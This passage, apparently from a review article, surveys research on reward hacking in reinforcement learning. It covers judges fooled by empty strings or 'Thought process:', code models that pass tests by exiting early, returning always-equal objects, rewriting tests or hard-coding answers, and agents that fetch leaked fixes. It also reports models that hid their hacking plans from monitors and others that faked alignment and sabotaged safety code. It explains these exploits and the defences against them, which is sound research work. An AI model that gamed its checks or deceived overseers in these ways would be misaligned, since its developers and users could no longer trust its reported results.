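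A judge can still make more errors overall than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its J was 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker in the same study. Most judges in their survey tend to err towards accepting answers, but one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

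### A better judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. Math-Verify graded each response first, and a judge model then regraded the ones it rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, this hybrid raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points over rule-based grading alone.

The team tried to improve that judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

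To check whether the reward still tracked correctness, the team sampled responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade them. The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades with rules alone and with the original judge. With the fine-tuned judge, the two stayed close for about 450 iterations, then the training reward rose sharply and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write either a single character such as `{` or long stretches of meaningless text, and the judge accepted both.

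The run's best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from training with rules alone, and accuracy then collapsed. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged at about step 400, and the best score was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with rules. On the science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. The untrained model scored 36.4% on the same test, and the rule-trained model scored 41.4%.

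The team then tested judges directly with 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted four of these kinds. An "explanation" claims that the answer is correct but doesn't give an answer, and a "claim of authority" has the model vouch for its own answer.

| Judge | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Explanation | Claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
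| Original 1.5B judge | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 21.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| general-verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

By these rates, the two judges look about equally weak, which does not explain why the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, came closer to an explanation by testing exact strings rather than categories. The fine-tuned judge accepted `{` on 63% of the same problems, and the original on 13%. A policy repeats one string that works, so an average over many similar strings can hide the weakness it exploits.

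The two xVerify models almost never accepted a worthless answer. They are discriminative judges, which output a verdict directly, while the others in the table are generative and write out their reasoning first. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify-3B as the second opinion, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, with no late collapse. Lyu and colleagues also found no exploitation in six runs with xVerify-0.5B, even though they had taught the policies the worthless strings beforehand.

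Huang and colleagues suggest that a worthless answer can steer a generative judge's reasoning before it reaches a verdict. This cannot fully explain why judges accept such answers, because other judges do so even when the prompt allows them only one word. Training a judge to separate right answers from wrong ones may protect it more than the lack of written reasoning does.

### Ten responses with no answer in them

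The evidence on one-word verdicts comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which began with a failed training run. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses were just the words "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

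The team then tested ten such responses on other judges. Four were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that might open a solution, including "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. They submitted each as the response to about 18,000 questions from five test sets and gave the judge the correct reference answer. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

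| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst response and test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

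For training, a judge's worst case matters more than its average, because a policy needs only one response that the judge wrongly accepts. General-verifier has a low average acceptance rate for such responses, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems. GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as their outside reference, also accepted many of these responses, so the gap they measured may understate how far the training reward had diverged from correctness.

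Qwen2.5-72B accepted almost nothing in Huang and colleagues' study but two-thirds of the responses in Zhao and colleagues' study, probably in large part because the prompts differed. Huang and colleagues showed general-purpose judges only the key and the answer, and told them to reject nonsense. Zhao and colleagues included the question, and when they removed it, the judge's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. They suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the key with their own solution instead of the response. That would also fit their finding that the 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 judges gave more false positives than the 7B and 14B ones.

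Removing the question helps less in subjects other than mathematics, where a judge often needs it to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. On one set of general questions, removing it lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the false positive rate in some cases and raised it in others. The rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% for Qwen2.5-72B on a multi-subject question set, but rose from 12.8% to 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K.

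### Newer judges

The judges in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. Lyu and colleagues tested two open models from 2026 on the 471 problems that Huang and colleagues had used, with fixed strings for each kind of worthless answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted `{` on 84.7% of the problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other strings. A recent model can therefore still accept a worthless answer, even if it rejects most of the strings. Lyu and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 with its reasoning mode off, so the result may not hold when the model reasons before its verdict.

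They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned most of the policies on a mix of correct answers and worthless strings, because the policy rarely wrote such strings on its own. In 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the judge. It started with the string that had the highest product of two rates: how often the policy wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. Policies without this fine-tuning did not exploit the judge in 300 steps.

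That negative result does not show that unprepared policies are safe, because each of these runs produced only 76,800 responses. The run in which Huang and colleagues saw the rewards separate had produced about 3.7 million by iteration 450, based on its stated batch size. That policy had not been taught to write a brace either.

### Empty responses

Training can also collapse in a much shorter run. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the only source of reward. They did not show the policy any exploits. They used ten random seeds, and each run produced 8,000 responses over 500 steps. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses, which happened in five of the ten runs. In those five runs, the policy's responses also shrank to almost nothing. On GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed.

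Of the 13,190 false positives in the 20 runs, 88% were empty responses that the judge marked correct. Gupta and Joshi report that the policies settled into writing nothing within about 170 steps. Most of the other false positives don't fit one pattern, but more than 200 on GSM8K repeated the standard sentence that tells a chatbot it is a helpful assistant.

The runs described as collapsed had very different outcomes. In one GSM8K run, the judge accepted 5,629 wrong responses (false positives), and 7.3% of the responses it rewarded were right. The other two runs had 275 and 236 false positives, and about 80% of their rewarded responses were right. A few extreme runs also greatly raise the averages. On MATH, the mean is 655 false positives per run and the median is 168.

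A stronger policy used the exploit less. With Qwen2.5-7B and the same judge, three runs on MATH had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold. This fits what Lyu and colleagues observed: their policies exploited judges only on hard problems. Few genuine attempts at such problems earn a reward, so a worthless response that the judge accepts gets a larger advantage.

Li and colleagues also replaced the judge with general-verifier. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the responses were false positives. When a response stopped before giving an answer, the judge generated one in its reasoning and then marked it correct. Huang and colleagues had used general-verifier as a second check and saw no sign of hacking. Their policy was larger and could generate up to 8,192 tokens, so it probably left fewer responses unfinished.

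An offline test would not have predicted these failures. Li and colleagues tested general-verifier on MATH with the ten responses from Zhao and colleagues and found a false positive rate of about zero. Zhao and colleagues had measured 66.8% for the same model and benchmark with a blank space alone. The two teams may have read the verdict differently, because Li and colleagues use the first word a judge writes, while general-verifier writes its reasoning before its verdict.

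### Wrong answers in a better layout

A policy can also keep writing full answers but learn a style that the judge scores higher. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes an accidental case from a project on training models to decline unanswerable questions. The project trained four models on four task mixtures, for 16 runs in all. One run trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

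After about 400 uneventful steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a factual test not used in training, rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. The same judge scored both the training answers and the test, so the test could not expose the judge's errors.

Su then checked whether the responses contained the reference answer. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the answer, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. GPT-4o marked between 32.0% and 34.0% correct in five repeated gradings, so its error was not due to chance. Su does not explain why the judged accuracy on this sample is so far below the 95% in the training curves.

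The model had started to write longer responses with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". To test the effect of layout, Su had GPT-4o restructure other models' responses without changing their answers, then graded them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the restructuring.

The test supports only part of Su's claim that formatting caused the whole jump. Layout added 7 to 17 points to the scores of models that had not learned the trick. That is a large bias, but it did not bring the untrained model to 31.3%, let alone 95%. The "Key context" sections also contained invented facts, which may have persuaded the judge in a way that headings alone do not.

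The exploit in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, was closer to the meaningless text that Huang and colleagues saw. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its requests to other software, and the judge wrongly approved the requests.

### Repairing the judge

The simplest fix is a rule that rejects a known exploit before the judge sees it. Lyu and colleagues blocked one string in each of four runs, and the policy exploited a different string every time. When they blocked the first string that the policy had exploited in an earlier run, the next exploit appeared only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

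A broader check may work better. In *Gaia2*, an additional check on the style of the agent's output stopped the exploit. Su replaced the judge's long prompt, which had many worked examples, with a five-line instruction to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem did not return in later runs, but it had appeared in only one of the original 16, so its absence is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it.

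Zhao and colleagues changed the judge itself. They started from 160,000 graded responses that another team had used to train the Multi-sub RM judge in the table above. They added 20,000 responses that begin a solution and stop, all labelled wrong. To make these, they had GPT-4o mini solve problems and kept only the first sentence of each solution, such as one that restates what the problem asks for. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set.

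The smaller of the resulting judges, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten test responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Most of this improvement came from the ordinary training data, since Multi-sub RM, which was trained without the truncated examples, already accepted them only 1.1% of the time on average. Adding the truncated examples mainly lowered the remaining high rates, such as 11.5% for a blank space on one test set. Master-RM-7B also agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the new judges, so their test does not show whether a policy would find another response that the judges wrongly accept.

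Li and colleagues first searched for short strings that a judge would accept in place of an answer, building them from words that the judge assigned a high probability of coming next. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats. The other half combined the strings with ordinary wrong answers, all labelled wrong. Finally, they repeated the ten training runs on each dataset with the fine-tuned model as the judge.

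| Ten runs with each judge | MATH, original | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Right answers during training | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| Runs that ended with very short responses | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

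Accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74, although the team had built its training examples around other strings. Stopping the false rewards is not enough for a weak policy to learn to solve problems. In three of the 20 hardened runs (last row), responses still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average, even though the judge rarely rewarded wrong ones.

Li and colleagues also repeated their search and found 3,954 new trigger strings. The hardened judge accepted at least one of them on 10.25% of problems. This rate is a worst case, because a policy would have to find the right string for each problem.

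The choice of fine-tuning examples mattered more for Omni-Judge, a judge based on Llama 3. Fine-tuning it on the strings in the proportions the search had found left its error rate on unfamiliar strings at about 32%, no better than before. When the team gave each of nine kinds of string equal weight, the rate fell to 10%. They could not show that this helps when training a policy, because their small policy never found the weak points even in the original Omni-Judge.

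Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The test of the hardened judge used one policy with half a billion parameters. Nobody has tested the judge against the 7-billion-parameter policies that learned to output the brace and "Thought Process:", or over runs as long as theirs.

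## Code models and the programs that run their output

A judge has to interpret a response, so persuasive or empty text can mislead it. A code checker runs the response instead, but it computes the reward partly from signals that the model's own program produces. A code model can therefore interfere with its grading in ways that a math model can't.

### What a code grader reads

Katy's problem becomes a programming task if the prompt asks for a function that takes the two parts of a ratio and a total, and returns the amount of sugar. A test might call the function with 7, 13 and 120 and check that the result equals 42.

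If the model writes its code outside the code block that the software extracts, the code doesn't run and earns no reward even if it is correct, just as a correct math answer outside the box earns none. Otherwise, the test harness runs the code and reads its exit status, its printed output, a test summary, or some combination of these. The exit status is a number that a program passes to the operating system when it ends, and 0 means success by convention. The harness can compare the printed output with the expected text. The test summary is a testing tool's report of which tests passed.

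These signals usually reflect whether the code works, but code that doesn't work can also produce them. Ray (2026) warns in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* that a checker can reward wrong code if it runs only the visible tests or accepts printed output as evidence of correctness. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) lists exploits from other training experiments, including early exits, objects that compare equal to everything, hard-coded test cases and rewritten evaluators. The table applies such exploits to the sugar function and adds an ordinary bug.

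| What the submitted program does | Why the harness accepts it | Would more tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with a success status before the test runs | It reads only the exit status | No |
| Returns an object that compares equal to anything | The comparison with 42 succeeds | No |
| Prints a message that the test passed | It looks for that message | No |
| Changes the test so that it always passes | It trusts the test's report | No |
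| Returns 42 for every input | The only test expects 42 | Yes |
| Calculates the amount but rounds it down | 42 is a whole number | Yes |

All six programs receive the same reward as a correct one. A test with a ratio of 1:2 and a total of 100 would catch the last two, because its answer is 33⅓, but more tests would not catch the first four, because those programs control the signal the harness reads.

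### Hacks and ordinary bugs

A wrong program that passes its tests is a false positive whatever the reason, but researchers separate exploits from bugs because training affects them differently. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. One task asked for the largest number below n that divides n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, which are prime, so the correct answer to both was 1. A trained model wrote a program that returned 1 for every input, with a comment about overriding the implementation to make the test pass. On another task, a model wrote a general sorting algorithm that left out a boundary condition. This program also passed the visible tests, but nothing in it depended on their inputs. The team counts only the first program as reward hacking.

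Making this distinction requires reading the code. Khalifa and colleagues used GPT-5 nano as a monitor and compared its labels with human labels. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, so the monitor's counts are useful but approximate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents can easily hard-code or edit the tests. On this benchmark, a language-model judge detected clear cases well, and held-out tests added little.

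Weak tests are also common in larger benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gives models real bug reports from open-source projects and checks their patches with the projects' tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan (2026) that used a program to search for wrong patches that pass these tests. The program found such a patch for 18.4% of the sampled tasks on its first attempt and for 28.5% after repeated attempts. The figure for R2E-Gym, a set of training environments, was at least 25.0%. These are shares of tasks with a gap in their tests, and the share of wrong patches that pass could be much lower. Closing the gaps is hard because 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote wrongly rejected the reference patch.

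Rajan also examined 134 public submissions to see whether the gaps matter in practice. Zhang reports that pass rates were inflated on the vulnerable tasks. This is a correlation in finished models, so it does not show how training on such tests affects a model.

### A number game with an editable test

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code, an environment that makes hacking easy to measure. The policy receives some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. For the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, one solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10. The policy also receives the test file and must return it with the solution file, so it can change the test or the target. The training reward depends on the returned test and on basic formatting. A separate check, not used in training, compares the expression with the original problem. A response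 is a hack if it passes the returned test but fails the separate check.

The team first trained eight open models with GRPO directly. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and also found that reinforcement learning elicited hacking less readily than expected. It suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry a hack over from one problem to another.

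The results changed when Khalifa and colleagues added a common preliminary step, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions (distillation). They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the editable test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked to cheat. The filter could not remove them because it used the same faulty test that they exploited.

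After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to between 80% and 90%, and to over 96% in the final evaluation. Neither model had learned to hack without the fine-tuning. Their true success rate fell as they hacked more. The hacking rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

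The proportion of hacks in the data seems to matter as well as their number. In another experiment with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 100 of them hacks, Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time. It had hacked far less after training on more hacks mixed with many more honest solutions. Raising the proportion from 5% to 10% or 20% made hacking start earlier in all three small models tested.

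The examples also determined which hack a model used. After distillation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test to return "true", as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from reinforcement alone, left the test intact and changed the target. On the problem above, it failed to reach the target of 57, so it replaced 57 with 175, the value of the expression it had found.

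Khalifa and colleagues then tested three trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with up to three of the tests visible to the models. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the monitor labelled 38% of those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as hacks, up from 3% for the original model. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41%. The models now hard-coded answers instead of rewriting the test, so they had learned more than one way to hack. However, these shares could also rise if the models produced fewer genuine solutions, because the denominator includes only solutions that pass.

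The most effective repair was removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data. Hacking stayed near zero, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 78% of the problems without it. An instruction not to edit the test also reduced hacking, but a strict version reduced legitimate solutions to zero. When the team told the model to use the loophole during training and removed that instruction for testing, the model hacked almost every time in training but almost never in testing.

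The team also tried penalties that cut the reward for a detected hack from 1 to as little as 0.25. This kept the hack rate below 20%, and honest success continued to improve. Even under the largest penalty, a hack earns more reward than a failed attempt, and GRPO's rescaling magnifies that difference, just as it magnifies a small format bonus. The penalty can therefore favour honest work only in groups where at least one response solves the problem.

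*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) tested another fix in the same environment. A policy trained only on the editable test quickly learned to exploit it. When the team added a learned reward for resembling demonstrations, the policy hacked little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations were hacks.

### A hack that failed, disappeared and returned

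In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let the policy rewrite its test function without suggesting that it do so. They trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned 3 more.

Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but usually failed because their new tests still checked for specific results that their own code could not produce. After about 10 steps, they mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, but few attempts succeeded. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. The same three phases occurred with all five random seeds for each model.

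Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts taught the models what output would pass. They have stronger evidence that the models returned to hacking because honest attempts earned too few rewards. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never returned to hacking, while Llama found fewer and did return to it. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models return to hacking sooner.

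GRPO's formula helps to explain this. If every response earns either a high or a low reward, and a share q earns the high one, each response in that share gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

Wu and Tang sampled 16 responses per problem. If a group has one successful hack and no correct solutions, the hack gets an advantage of √15, or about +3.87. If the group also has eight correct solutions, the same hack gets √(7/9), or about +0.88. A hack therefore gets the strongest reinforcement on problems the policy cannot solve.

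To detect and repair hacking, Wu and Tang used the models' internal activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations unrelated to programming, such as closing a support ticket with or without fixing the problem. One sentence in each pair described an illegitimate shortcut and the other did not. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences over 60 of the pairs and used the result as a "shortcut" direction. The more closely a response's activations align with this direction, the higher its shortcut score. Hacks scored higher than other responses. Similar directions for deception and for awareness of being tested separated the two groups less well.

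Their repair, Advantage Modification, compares each response's score with the others in its group. If the score is z standard deviations above the mean, the response's reward r becomes

$$r' = r\,\bigl(1-\alpha S(z)\bigr), \qquad S(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Responses with below-average scores keep their reward. At α = 2, the setting Wu and Tang chose, the change can turn a reward into a penalty, though they describe it as a discount. A successful hack normally earns 3.5 points. With z = 1, it would earn 0.94 at α = 1, still more than code that merely compiles, and −1.62 at α = 2. This change of sign may explain why Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2. A correct solution with an above-average score also loses its reward.

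The table shows how often each trained model hacked when it could edit the tests, and how many LeetCode problems it solved when it could not edit them.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacks | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacks | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Access, no repair | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction suppressed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
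| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The repair recovered most of the lost ability and gave similar reductions in hacking with two Qwen3 models, but it left far more hacking than denying access did. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler, and present the editable test as a way to study hacking. They describe taking the score from the last token of the prompt, but the activations there are identical for every response in a group, so the penalty would always be zero. The results imply that the score came from the responses instead.

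### Weak tests and wrong programs

Zhang studied errors already present in a widely used set of tests. MBPP is a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, once with the original tests as the reward and once with only the extra tests, using five random seeds for each version. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

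Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. Zhang's figures cover all training responses. With the original tests as the reward, 58.8% of responses earned it, including 50.0% that passed both sets of tests and 8.8% that passed only the original ones. With the extra tests as the reward, 50.4% earned it. If the extra tests are the standard of correctness, the 8.8% are false positives and account for the whole difference.

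That standard has errors too. Zhang audited all 2,821 recorded false positives and could confirm wrong code in 47.6% of them (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others included correct programs that an extra test had rejected, programs that ran out of time, and cases with invalid test inputs. Under an earlier version of the audit rules, the share with wrong code was 68.8%.

On 292 tasks outside the training set, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the model trained without them. The 90% interval ran from −0.42 to +0.74, which excludes the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as the limit. However, both models gained only 1.6 to 2.9 points over the original model, depending on the benchmark, so there was little improvement for the weak tests to reduce.

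The false positives also did not become more common during training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error. Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek coding model and a small Llama model, and later trained both for 800 steps. None of the 12 longer runs met the criterion for growth that Zhang had set in advance. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

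Most of the wrong programs seem to reflect mistakes the models already made before training. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from each untrained model and recorded which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These results predicted where false positives would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the Qwen model. On tasks where the samples included such solutions, 45.9% of rewarded responses in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

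### Why these false positives did not spread

Rewriting the test works on every problem, so a policy that earns a reward this way on one task becomes more likely to do it on the next, where it can be rewarded again. The gaps in MBPP, by contrast, are specific to each task, so a wrong way to reverse a list earns nothing on a task about prime numbers. In the multiplication experiments of *Wrong the Same Way*, accepted errors also grew more readily when many problems shared them, although nobody has tested this explanation directly on code.

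Once a model knows how to disable the test, the hack succeeds almost every time, while an honest attempt at a hard problem usually fails. A model that tries to solve the task but writes a buggy program still needs luck to pass. If a correct program and a buggy one pass in the same group, they get the same advantage, so the reward does not favour the bug. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with any passing response, all the passing responses were false positives, but even these groups did not make such errors more common over time.

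The original MBPP tests accept about 18% of programs that fail the extra tests and reject few that pass them, so J from the earlier theory is about 0.8. It stays high because the wrong programs remain varied. On the task with the largest persistent gap, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs. In the environments with editable tests, J falls toward zero as hacks replace other wrong responses.

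Zhang's result covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short tasks. A search of the false positives found no signs of deliberate hacks, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a policy learned to hard-code the visible tests. Access to an exploit is not enough by itself to make a model hack, since six of the eight models trained directly on Countdown-Code did not learn to do so.

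### Rules that only list the examples

A policy can use a general shortcut without tampering with the checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound. The models had to write a short logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker ran the rule as a program and compared its output with the labels.

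A model can pass this check by listing the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Some models wrote such lists openly, and others wrote them as a rule that named particular cars. The output matches every label without explaining what makes a train eastbound, much as a function can pass its tests by hard-coding the expected results.

Helff and colleagues detected these lists by running the same output on an isomorphic copy of the problem, meaning one with the same logical structure. The copy gave the trains and cars new names but kept their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list that mentions train 0 fails. The check needs no access to the model's reasoning. However, a rule that identified every eastbound train by its own combination of colours would pass without capturing a general pattern.

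The table shows the results on the 250 hardest problems. "Solved" means that the rule passed the renamed check, and "listed" means that the output passed only the original check.

| Model | Solved | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 problem |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 problems |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 problems |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | none |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 problems |
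| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 problems |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | none |
| GPT-4o | 1% | none |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR, but the counts support a weaker claim. The team reports that every model that listed answers had received RLVR training, though it had to presume this for OpenAI's models. Two OLMo-3 models with RLVR training never listed answers. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, did list them, which suggests that the amount of training matters.

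A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and one by the renamed check. With the original check as the reward, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renamed check stalled, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renamed check as the reward, no gap appeared. The policy could not edit its checker, so a false positive can spread without write access. As with the editable tests, the same trick worked on every problem.

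### Forged results in deployed systems

Larger models have used output exploits in realistic environments. Khalifa and colleagues summarise an OpenAI study in which o3-mini had access to the program and its tests during training. The model learned to rewrite grading scripts and override verification functions. Under further optimisation pressure, it kept hacking but no longer revealed the plan in its written reasoning.

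In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model on coding environments from the company's production training. The exploits all concerned the output protocol: exiting early with a success status, returning an object that compares equal to anything, and changing how the testing tool reports results. The team had first told the model about these exploits, in additional training documents or in the prompt. The study therefore shows that real training environments can reinforce known hacks, but it does not measure how often a model would discover them.

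Khalifa and colleagues report its main finding, which is that the models afterward also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. Zhang points out that the bugs in the MBPP experiment look like honest attempts and so lack the cheating that may have led to this wider misbehaviour. That difference is a plausible reason to treat the two kinds of false positive separately, but Zhang's experiment did not test it.

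### Answers found elsewhere

Many other reports of cheating describe agents that look for an existing solution. Such an agent may submit correct code, in which case better tests would not help. The grader reads the result correctly, and the pass is a false positive only because of how the agent got the answer.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) is entirely about this behaviour. Gui ran nine models three times on each of 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. The agents could read files but not edit them, they had no internet access, and Gui had removed later versions of the code. Nearly every model still searched for the solution. They looked for later changes in the project's history, then for deleted data in its version-control storage, and finally for copies elsewhere on the machine.

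None of these searches could succeed, so the study measures attempts, not rewards. It counts even listing the installed libraries as an attempt. Gui accepts that checking the installed packages was probably ordinary engineering on a task about a faulty build system. Gui interprets the searches as a habit learned in training environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but the study did not train any models to test it.

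Searches for an existing fix do succeed in less protected environments. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, and found that 63% had retrieved the fix. Those runs accounted for about 55 points of the model's 87.1% score. After Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%, which suggests that the model could solve most of those tasks without retrieving the fix. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

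Gui found almost no such searches by Claude Opus 4.8 and concludes that recent Claude models have overcome the problem. Cursor's audit contradicts that conclusion for an environment where searching works. Counts of cheating also depend on how researchers define it. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) counts downloads, searches of the project's history and attempts to recall the published solution from training, while Gui treats recall as legitimate.

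### Rates that combine the two

Some evaluations cover both kinds of behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task setup, and Gui notes that METR's cases also include leaked solutions. METR reports that the models disavowed such strategies when asked about them. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests 13 models on tasks where they can tamper with evaluation functions, infer answers from nearby data or skip verification steps.

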